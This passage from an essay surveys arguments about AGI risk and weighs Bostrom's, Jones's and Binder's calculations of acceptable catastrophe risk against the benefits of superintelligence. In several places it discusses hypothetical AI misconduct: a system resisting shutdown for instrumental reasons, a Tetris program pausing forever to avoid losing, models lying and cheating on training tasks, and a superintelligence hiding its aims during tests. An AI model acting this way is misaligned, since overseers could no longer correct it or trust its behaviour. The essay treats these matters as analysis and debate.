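Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and computer entrepreneur, has a different reason for thinking that people would stay in control. In *A Thousand Brains*, he treats intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he thinks such a model has no more aims of its own than a map does. A general can plan an invasion with the same map that a merchant uses to plan a trading journey.

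Hawkins's argument relies on a division within the brain. The neocortex learns what a coffee cup feels like and what a traffic signal means, while hunger, fear and sexual desire come from older parts. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, by datadoodle, recounts an exchange in which the writer Sam Harris told Hawkins that there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins replied that machines would have only the parts of the brain that people gave them, and that the old drives would be useless to them. He accepted that there was risk, but not that it was existential.

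Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* uses an argument from evolution to reach a similar conclusion. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Hawkins is right that a model of the world need not have aims. A program that only forecasts the weather has no goal that taking over a power station would serve. But people also want systems that act, and companies already sell them. Such systems need some way to rank the possible results of their actions. Once someone gives a system a goal and lets it act, the model's lack of aims no longer guarantees that the system is safe.

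Much like Hawkins, Byrnes describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm and locates the drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But he worries about the drives that engineers would have to supply in their place. A future program, he writes, will have an empty space labelled "reward function", and nobody knows how to fill it so that a very capable system won't try to kill everyone. Hawkins must also assume that engineers will either leave aims out or choose safe ones.

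### How a system could pursue the wrong end

The simplest way for people to lose control of what the algorithm learns to do is to give it an objective that leaves out something they care about. In a New York Times essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) called the usual practice of building machines and feeding objectives into them a mistake, because it benefits people only if they write down their objectives completely and correctly.

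Domingos accepts a mild version of this point. He warned in 2018 that AI systems tend to take instructions too literally, and advised readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time "at all costs". Suppose the car can drive carefully and take 30 minutes, or drive fast and take 25 minutes with a 1% chance of injuring someone. If its objective is to minimise the time, it drives fast. Adding a penalty for injuries helps only if the penalty is large enough. The expected cost of driving fast is

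25 + 0.01 × *w*

where *w* is the penalty for an injury, measured in minutes. The car still drives fast unless *w* exceeds 500. People would have to think of everything that matters and also give each thing a suitable weight.

Programs have exploited such gaps in practice. Byrnes cites one that played Tetris and paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. He acknowledges that many researchers now consider this worry out of date, because a language model asked to help make paperclips usually understands the request as a person would. He replies that language models learn this understanding from human writing. A learner driven by a reward function written in code would have no such guide to what the programmer meant.

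A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct objective. Suppose engineers train a delivery drone by rewarding it for reaching the customer, but every customer in the training area happens to have a green door. Flying to the customer and flying to the nearest green door earn the same reward, so the drone could learn either aim. The difference appears only when the drone flies somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

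Byrnes thinks a learner that kept learning while in use would correct most of these errors, because each mistake would lead to a lower reward. But the lower reward would help little if the mistake were irreversible. For example, a system might copy itself to outside computers or rewrite its own reward function.

Either kind of error can be minor, such as a drone flying to the wrong door. The argument that misalignment could be much worse relies on instrumental convergence, an idea developed by Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. They argue that systems with very different aims would have reasons to do some of the same things, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

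Suppose a system gets one point for each parcel it sorts. It expects to sort a million parcels in a year if it keeps running, and half a million if people switch it off in the middle of the year, which it thinks has a 10% chance of happening. If it could make sure of staying on, its expected score would change by

*p* × (*V* − *W*) − *c*

where *p* is the chance of being switched off, *V* and *W* are the scores with and without the extra running time, and *c* is the cost of preventing the switch-off. Here the change is 50,000 − *c*. The calculation would be the same for a system that proved theorems or wrote spam, because nothing in the formula depends on what the points are for.

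The parcel sorter could have a reason to stay on without having a survival instinct, which answers the claim that AI would be safe because it lacks one. But the formula doesn't show that every system would resist being switched off. If a system can't interfere with its own switch, *c* is effectively infinite. *c* could also be very large if the system's aims included obeying people. The danger therefore comes from systems that can interfere and whose makers failed to give them a strong enough reason not to.

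Byrnes and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about how hard it would be to supply that reason. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from preferences about how one acts along the way. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may use all their intelligence to be one, without looking for loopholes. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have both kinds of preferences. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that preferences about results would displace the others unless someone invented a way to prevent it, though he notes that a commenter disputes this reading.

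### A learner that arrives suddenly

If a new learner improved slowly, people could discover these problems while it was still weak. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that they may not have the chance. He points out that the human genome is small and that the brain design it specifies has changed little since humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with that one design have invented farming, science and rockets. He infers that a fairly simple algorithm, which researchers have not yet found, can figure out almost anything. He fears this general learning algorithm and expects someone to discover it.

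He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, so he expects the discovery to come as a surprise. Until then, the new approach would look like a curiosity, worse than existing products. He guesses that once it did anything impressive, turning it into superintelligence would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over two years at most. He says the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

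His reason is that language models get most of their ability by imitating people. Imitation brings quick gains, but progress gets harder beyond what people already know. A learner that doesn't imitate people has to work everything out from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself board games. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to get it far beyond any human.

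He also guesses that a single gaming graphics chip would be enough to train a system to human level. Tens of thousands of groups or individuals could then do it, and governments could not control the technology by watching large data centres. Researchers would have to work out how to control such a system before most people had any reason to take it seriously. Testing would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning might fail to do something dangerous during a test but learn how a month later.

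Yudkowsky and Soares also emphasise that people may get only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not correct a system that was already able to overpower them.

Byrnes thinks the good behaviour of today's models gives little reassurance about this future learner. In his partly made-up example, a model has to prove a difficult theorem, and its chance of producing a correct proof before any training is 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict human text raises the chance to 0.1%, a factor of 10⁴⁷. Later training, which rewards good answers, raises it to 30%, a factor of only 300. Because the model's abilities come mostly from human behaviour, some human decency comes with them. An algorithm that learned only from rewards would not get this benefit. The same concern seems to apply to the superlearner planned by Ineffable Intelligence, which is meant to learn without imitating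 people.

Byrnes makes clear that much of this is guesswork, and he declines to argue for his belief that language models won't reach superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader objected that the success of language models is the main reason people expect superintelligence soon, so if these models stall, there is little reason to expect a better approach within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm. Another reader noted that several newer network designs match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third replied that all these designs might share a limitation that a different approach would lack. A fourth hoped that a system that learns in use would learn badly before it learned well, which would give people a visible warning.

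The brain shows that some physical process can learn in a very general way, but not that the process is simple to write down or that an early version would be only a few person-years from the finished one. Byrnes offers a test of one of his premises. He expects that language models will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about their limits. If a brain-like system reached the level of a mediocre office worker and stayed there for ten years despite heavy investment, he would be wrong about the speed of progress.

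He also finds some hope in the brain. Most people care about others, and he thinks the genome produces this through the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. If researchers worked out those lines in time, engineers could write something similar for a machine. His pessimism therefore depends on researchers finding the learning algorithm before the code for compassion.

### Whether theory can predict AI behaviour

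Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the claim that AI will inevitably destroy humanity, though he takes the danger seriously. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he objects to deriving this outcome from instrumental convergence. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". In his experience, attempts to predict from first principles how a model will generalise have repeatedly failed.

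He also argues, more specifically, that the theory assumes a system pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex, because they inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing in their training data. He still thinks a model could become destructive for reasons other than a drive for power.

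In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that nobody ever denied that real systems are complicated. He thinks that if Amodei's years in the laboratory have taught him why the dire predictions would fail, and fail in a way that is good for humanity, Amodei owes the public the concrete reasoning, because otherwise he is asking people to accept his authority. Häggström also objects to the word "inevitably", which he considers an unfair description of the theory.

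Häggström is right that unpredictability alone is not reassuring. If simple stories about AI tend to be wrong, then Domingos's story, in which a system keeps the goal it was given and people check the results, is probably wrong too. Amodei's objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of disaster, but it doesn't show that disaster is unlikely.

His point about humanlike motivations is better evidence because it comes from observing real models. But it applies only to systems that learn mainly from human writing, and Byrnes's argument concerns a learner that doesn't. Having many motivations also wouldn't remove the reasons to acquire resources, since resources are useful for most of them. Motivations such as honesty or respect for other people's decisions would help if they were strong enough to outweigh those reasons.

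### What would count against each side

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for catastrophe has no standard version they can respond to. They are not neutral, because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But Yudkowsky had admitted something similar in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that he had failed several times to produce a well-organised list of his reasons and was publishing a poorly organised one instead.

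The title of their essay also raises a more serious problem, which is that it may seem that no observation could count against the theory. Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims. If so, good behaviour could come from a safe system or from a dangerous one waiting for an opportunity.

How much a passed test should raise confidence that a system is safe depends on the test. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In an ordinary test, a safe system behaves well 99% of the time and a dangerous one 95% of the time, because it has little to gain by misbehaving. A pass then raises the probability that the system is safe only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the testers offer the system what looks like a real chance to escape unnoticed. If a safe system would still behave well 99% of the time but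 a dangerous one only 10%, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 91%. However, a very capable system might recognise the test, which would bring the 10% back up towards 95%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the premise that training won't reliably produce the aims its designers intend. Their argument would be weaker if developers could correctly predict which aims a training method would produce, even in systems that had a real opportunity to disobey. Domingos's argument depends on systems staying within their objectives and constraints as they become more capable. It would be weaker if more capable systems broke their constraints more often, despite their makers' efforts to prevent it.

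Byrnes predicts that the more developers train language models to succeed at tasks, rather than to imitate people, the more the models will lie and cheat. Researchers can test this now, and Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that recent "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than the previous generation did. Those reports are weak evidence, partly because some of the training tasks had fixable bugs that let models succeed by cheating. If the cheating disappeared after developers fixed the bugs, even as training on tasks increased, that would support Amodei's view over Byrnes's.

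## Calculations that weigh the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Discovering a general learning algorithm could be worth the risk of losing control of what it learns to do, if the benefits were large enough. Several philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits would justify. They mostly write about superintelligence or AI-driven economic growth, so their results apply to the algorithm only if it would lead to one of these. They also assume a chance of catastrophe rather than estimating it.

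### The benefits the models assume

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described the benefits he hopes AI will bring. He expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center". According to Häggström, the essay's central idea is that this could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Amodei suggests that this progress might eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

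In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes much more. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. It might also protect people from other dangers, such as war and new biological weapons. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

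These benefits are predictions, and nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do for medicine. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. But his model includes no such delay after a successful launch of superintelligence.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch fails,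 everyone dies at once.

Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that the chance of success has to be above about 3%, so *x* has to be below about 97%.

Now suppose that superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it improves medicine but can't stop ageing. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40

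and *x* has to be below one third. This may be a better guide to a general learning algorithm that proves very useful to doctors but falls well short of what Bostrom imagines. If life after the launch were also twice as good, each year would count double, and the limit would rise to two thirds. In general, the limit is

1 − (*q*₀ × *L*₀) / (*q*₁ × *L*₁)

where *L*₀ and *L*₁ are life expectancy without and with superintelligence, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life in each case. With 1,400 years and doubled quality, the limit is 98.6%.

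In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, two readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". The exact figure doesn't matter much, because any life expectancy above 400 years gives a limit above 90%. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, about 22% of people now alive would die first, but the limit would fall only to about 96%.

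The number of people who get the treatments matters far more. Another reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000. If 1% of people benefited, the average would be 53.6 years and the highest risk worth taking would be 25%. Bostrom discusses how the old and the young would differ over timing, but he leaves aside who would get more of the benefits.

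The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader objected that a nearly successful attempt at alignment could leave many people in servitude they couldn't escape. If that outcome were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the limit would be about 49%, and a worse outcome would lower it further.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. A reader replied that, under the rule, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom answered that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The rule shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and people may object for other reasons, including the inequality between those who die and those who live. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but the tables in his paper present these limits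 under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so the reader had grounds for that interpretation.

### How long to wait

Few people think the only options are to launch now or never. Waiting may be better if safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, but some people who would have benefited will die in the meantime.

Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, that research cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and that a person has a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. That person has a 50% chance of benefiting from a launch today. If the launch is a year later, the risk falls to 45% and the person's chance of benefiting is 97.5% × 55%, or about 54%, so waiting is better. If the risk starts at 20%, the chance of benefiting is 80% today and 97.5% × 82%, or just under 80%, a year later, so waiting a full year no longer helps.

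To find the exact point at which to stop waiting, measure everything as a share of what a successful launch is worth. Let *p* be the current risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m* and *n* be the yearly death rates before and after the launch. A year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about *r* × *p*. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, which is worth *n*, or one year out of 1,400. It costs *m* × (1 − *p*), because some people who would have benefited die first. The gains and the cost are equal when

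*p* = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *r*)

If research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes nine years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

Both fast and slow progress shorten the wait. If research halves the risk each year, the formula gives a delay of only four years for a starting risk of 50%, after which the risk is about 3%. If research cuts the risk by just 1% a year, the formula gives no delay for the same starting risk, because waiting a year would gain half a percentage point of safety and lose more than a point to deaths. The waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

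One reader worried that anyone who repeated this calculation every year would get the same delay each time and never launch. This isn't a problem as long as safety improves, because the limit stays at 19% while the risk falls towards it. People might still put off the launch for other reasons, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to get into the cold water yet.

Discounting, or giving less weight to years that are further away, has a much larger effect. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, the best time to wait before launching rises from zero to 29 years.

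A higher discount rate shortens the best delay before launch if life afterwards would be much better, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year. If life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the same change lengthens the delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

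People may also care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this with an estimate from health economics, which raises the delay in the second example from 6.7 to 8.4 years at a 3% discount rate. But the estimate comes from choices about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of a thousand years.

The calculations so far assume that research reduces the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks research would reduce it faster once a system capable of superintelligence existed, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version of the calculation, researchers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with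 a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still useful if the developers are willing to act on the results.

If Byrnes is right that a new kind of learner could arrive suddenly, the months after its discovery might not be the safest time to study it. A long head start for safety research would then be worth more than Bostrom assumes.

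### Life extension without superintelligence

Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that people now alive could get much longer lives without superintelligence. He does consider what would happen if they could. For example, if ageing-related decline slowed by 90% starting five years from now, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as now die in less than ten years, and the wait might be worthwhile. But this is a side case, and his main results assume that death rates stay at current levels.

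The objection matters little for the now-or-never rule. If there were a one-in-ten chance that ordinary medicine would let people live for 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 87%. The objection matters much more for the timing model. If ordinary medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to about 4% before launching, instead of 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would grow from nine years to 24.

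Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He saw this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance it already works, but hardly anyone has signed up. He accepted that if people were safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, his approach would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

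Another reader argued that superintelligence and no progress are not the only options, since more limited AI could improve medicine and decision-making with less danger. If existing AI would soon produce certain cures anyway, those cures would add little to the case for a general learning algorithm.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) considers a risk that recurs every year, rather than one taken only once, at launch. In his simplest example, people must decide when to stop using an AI that makes their consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction in each year that they use it.

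In Jones's model, each additional year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything that makes life worth living. The gain therefore justifies the risk until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in that year. Jones starts from a ratio of about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods add less to their lives.

How fast the ratio rises depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, called log utility, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. The ratio reaches ten only when people are about 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. By then, the chance that AI has caused extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, each doubling brings half the benefit of the one before, so no amount of wealth can raise welfare above a fixed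 ceiling. People would stop after about four and a half years, when they were 57% richer and had run about a 4% risk of extinction.

The same growth and danger thus lead to very different decisions. Jones doesn't claim to settle which decision is right, because that depends on quantities nobody can measure precisely. Stanford GSB reports that people with log utility would accept "a substantial chance" of extinction, but this result reflects the assumption of log utility more than people's actual preferences.

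The LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* points out that if AI doubled lifespans, even fairly cautious people in Jones's model might accept a double-digit chance of extinction. The ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life, because someone who has all the goods they want can still want to live longer. The hope of medical progress is therefore the main reason to accept the risk in Jones's model, as it is in Bostrom's, at least for people who are cautious about money.

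Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work by assuming that growth also continues without AI and that people can pause to improve safety. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code sometimes returned an answer that was only locally optimal, and pausing is optimal under the new code in cases where it was not under the old code. Users of a model can easily miss such an error because they have no observed outcome to compare the answer with.

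The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in "Regulating Transformative Technologies". They assume that nobody knows at first whether a new technology will cause a disaster, that people learn more over time, and that some of the damage would be irreversible. A simple example shows why these assumptions favour waiting. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, bringing 10 units a year for 20 years, or dangerous, causing a permanent loss of 150 units. Adopting it now would gain 25 units on average. But if two years of study would reveal which it is, people could wait, adopt it only if it proved safe, and gain 90 units on average.

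In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, because they would not bear all the damage.

The argument depends on people being able to learn about the technology without fully adopting it. This is plausible for a medical AI that one hospital tries before the others, but less plausible for a system that would cause harm only once it was powerful enough to get away with it.

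### Counting people who may never exist

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by their effects on particular people, in this case those now alive. On an impersonal view, all possible future lives count, so extinction would destroy far more than eight billion lives, while a delay would do relatively little harm.

Bostrom himself made this argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". If civilisation could last for a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years, and would justify a delay of almost that long. He also noted that people who care only about those now alive have much more reason to hurry.

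The figure of ten million years depends on waiting being safe. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving for 700 years. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, takes this into account. Its only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch is safe. Under Binder's rule, people should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of extinction from other dangers. If the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 82% in a year, it has grown by 2.5%, far more than a 0.1% risk of extinction, so the rule favours waiting.

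When research reduces the risk at a steady rate *r* and other dangers cause extinction at a rate *d*, the rule says to launch once the risk has fallen to

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

Binder's formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly chance of human extinction, *d*, in place of a person's yearly chance of death. For research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula favors waiting until the risk falls to 19%, while Binder's favors waiting until it is just under 1% if *d* is 0.1%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is therefore nine years for people now alive and 38 years for humanity as a whole. Much of the disagreement between the two views comes from this change, because individuals die at a rate of a few percent a year and humanity's yearly chance of extinction is, one hopes, much lower.

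The impersonal view doesn't always favour a long delay. If other dangers had a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, Binder's limit would rise to about 9% and the delay would fall to 17 years. Bostrom expects such dangers to grow as other technologies improve. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, faster economic growth can make long-term survival more likely, because richer societies spend more on safety and so get through the dangerous period sooner.

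Many readers thought Bostrom was wrong to leave future people out. One argued that if earlier generations had used the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he was examining one view among several without endorsing it as the whole truth. He thinks it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which different ethical views share influence over a decision. He also argued that governments act more in line with a person-affecting view, since they spend much more on their present citizens than on people of the distant future.

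The impersonal view can make a large difference even if people adopt it only partly. Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. People now alive could still expect to live for 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic timing model grew by at least four years. Bostrom's case for haste therefore depends on people putting almost no weight on future generations.

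### Consent and what people want

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his 2025 paper "Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything", he argued that no one should expose people to such a risk without their informed consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. But he thinks it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population for the most momentous action in history.

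The comparison with surgery makes the objection stronger. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analysis can still inform the choice. He added that the real decision about AI will probably not come from an ideally legitimate process, so it is worth asking how people should try to influence it. This is a reasonable account of what a calculation is for, but it means that the calculation alone can't justify a launch.

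Consent matters even more because people's interests differ. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's timing formula implies that someone with eight years left to live should want a launch once the risk has fallen to 54%, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait until it reaches 11%. A launch at 19%, the average person's limit, would be too late for the first person and too early for the second.

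Bostrom argues that if policy gives priority to the worse off, the launch should come sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour delay. He rejects it partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but it can't show how much anyone would value life at 900.

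Häggström also thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want. He expects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Overriding this reaction on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, and he rejects it when it means accepting a 95% chance of killing everyone.

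This is his guess, not a survey result. A reader cited contrary evidence on a related question, a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But a person can be fairly indifferent to the distant future and still refuse a 20% chance of dying next year.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. Bostrom had already discussed concern for relatives, which he thinks roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument applies only to relatives who are already alive. Häggström replies that he also cares about future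 generations, and Bostrom's calculation leaves this concern out.

### Which assumptions change the verdict

The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The last column uses a 20% risk of catastrophe as an example. In the rows marked "now or later", research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Choice | Assumption | Highest risk worth taking | Verdict at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
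| Now or never | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | Launch |
| Now or never | 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | Launch |
| Now or never | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | Launch |
| Now or never | Failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good | 49% | Launch |
| Now or never | 1,400 years, but for only 3,000 people | About 0.001% | Never launch |
| Now or never | Longer life has no value, and quality stays the same | 0% | Never launch |
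| Now or later | Only people now alive count | 19% | Wait 8 months |
| Now or later | The same, but ordinary medicine offers 200 years | 4% | Wait 16 years |
| Now or later | Only humanity's survival counts; other dangers are 0.1% a year | 1% | Wait 29 years |
| Keep using AI or stop | Jones's example with log utility | 33% over 40 years | Continue |
| Keep using AI or stop | Jones's example with a curvature of 2 | 4% over 4.5 years | Stop |

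At this level of risk, the conclusion is the same whether the extra life is 1,360 years or 20. It depends instead on whether most people share the benefits, whether waiting is possible, and whether future generations count. These are political and ethical questions that better forecasts of medical progress would not resolve.

The waiting times are also calculated as if somebody could choose the launch date. Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over it, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start to make its system safer, but he puts current leads at a few months. An easily copied algorithm would make such a pause even harder. If five groups had the algorithm, and each had a one-in-five chance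 of launching in a given year, the chance that all five would wait a year would be about a third.

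## Models of who would hold the algorithm and what they would do with it

The people who held the algorithm would decide whether to use it, and there could be one of them or a million. Calculations like Bostrom's instead treat humanity as one patient deciding whether to have one operation. If Domingos is right that the algorithm's effect depends on how it is used, then the effect also depends on who holds it. Wide access makes it more likely that somebody will use the algorithm to cause a disaster, while narrow access makes it easier for a small group to dominate everyone else. Researchers have mostly studied these dangers with thought experiments and simple models. Such models can show how the risk changes with the number of holders, but not how large it is.

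### One destructive user among many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But physicists learned this only by doing the research.

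The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks three features of the present world would make such a capability so dangerous:

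- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The more damage one attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a disease that killed billions, only one team in the world would have to succeed.

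Nobody has yet invented a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than care, but the record would look the same if no such technology were possible. Bostrom leaves open whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

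A general learning algorithm might not be a black ball itself, but it could speed up invention and so help people draw one sooner. If one invention in 10,000 is a black ball, a world that makes 100 inventions a year has about a 1% chance of drawing one each year. At 1,000 inventions a year, the chance is about 10%. Protective inventions would arrive faster too, but people would have less time to prepare for each dangerous one.

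The number of people who hold a dangerous capability matters as much as the capability itself. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of using it catastrophically in any year. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999999ⁿ

The annual risk is 0.001% with 10 holders, 1% with 10,000 and 63% with a million. Over 50 years, it would reach 0.05% with 10 holders and 39% with 10,000.

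The formula assumes that holders act independently, which may be wrong. For example, perhaps nobody is tempted in 99 years out of 100, but in the hundredth, during a war or the rise of a violent movement, each holder has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking. Each holder's average chance is still one in a million a year. But with a million holders, the yearly risk of at least one attack falls from 63% to 1%, though the bad year would bring about 100 attacks.

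Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if they could, and could not be deterred. Nobody has measured this share. As long as only specialists in certain laboratories could use a new technology, employers could screen out some of the dangerous people. Once anyone could use it, Bostrom thinks that even halving the number of dangerous people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

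This is because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Then 8,000 potential attackers have a 78% chance of being enough, and 4,000 still have a 72% chance.

Even a few holders can be dangerous if they have strong reasons to attack. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed the other's weapons by striking first, which would have given each a reason to attack before the other did. If ten rival states each had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be almost 10%.

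### When defenders have it too

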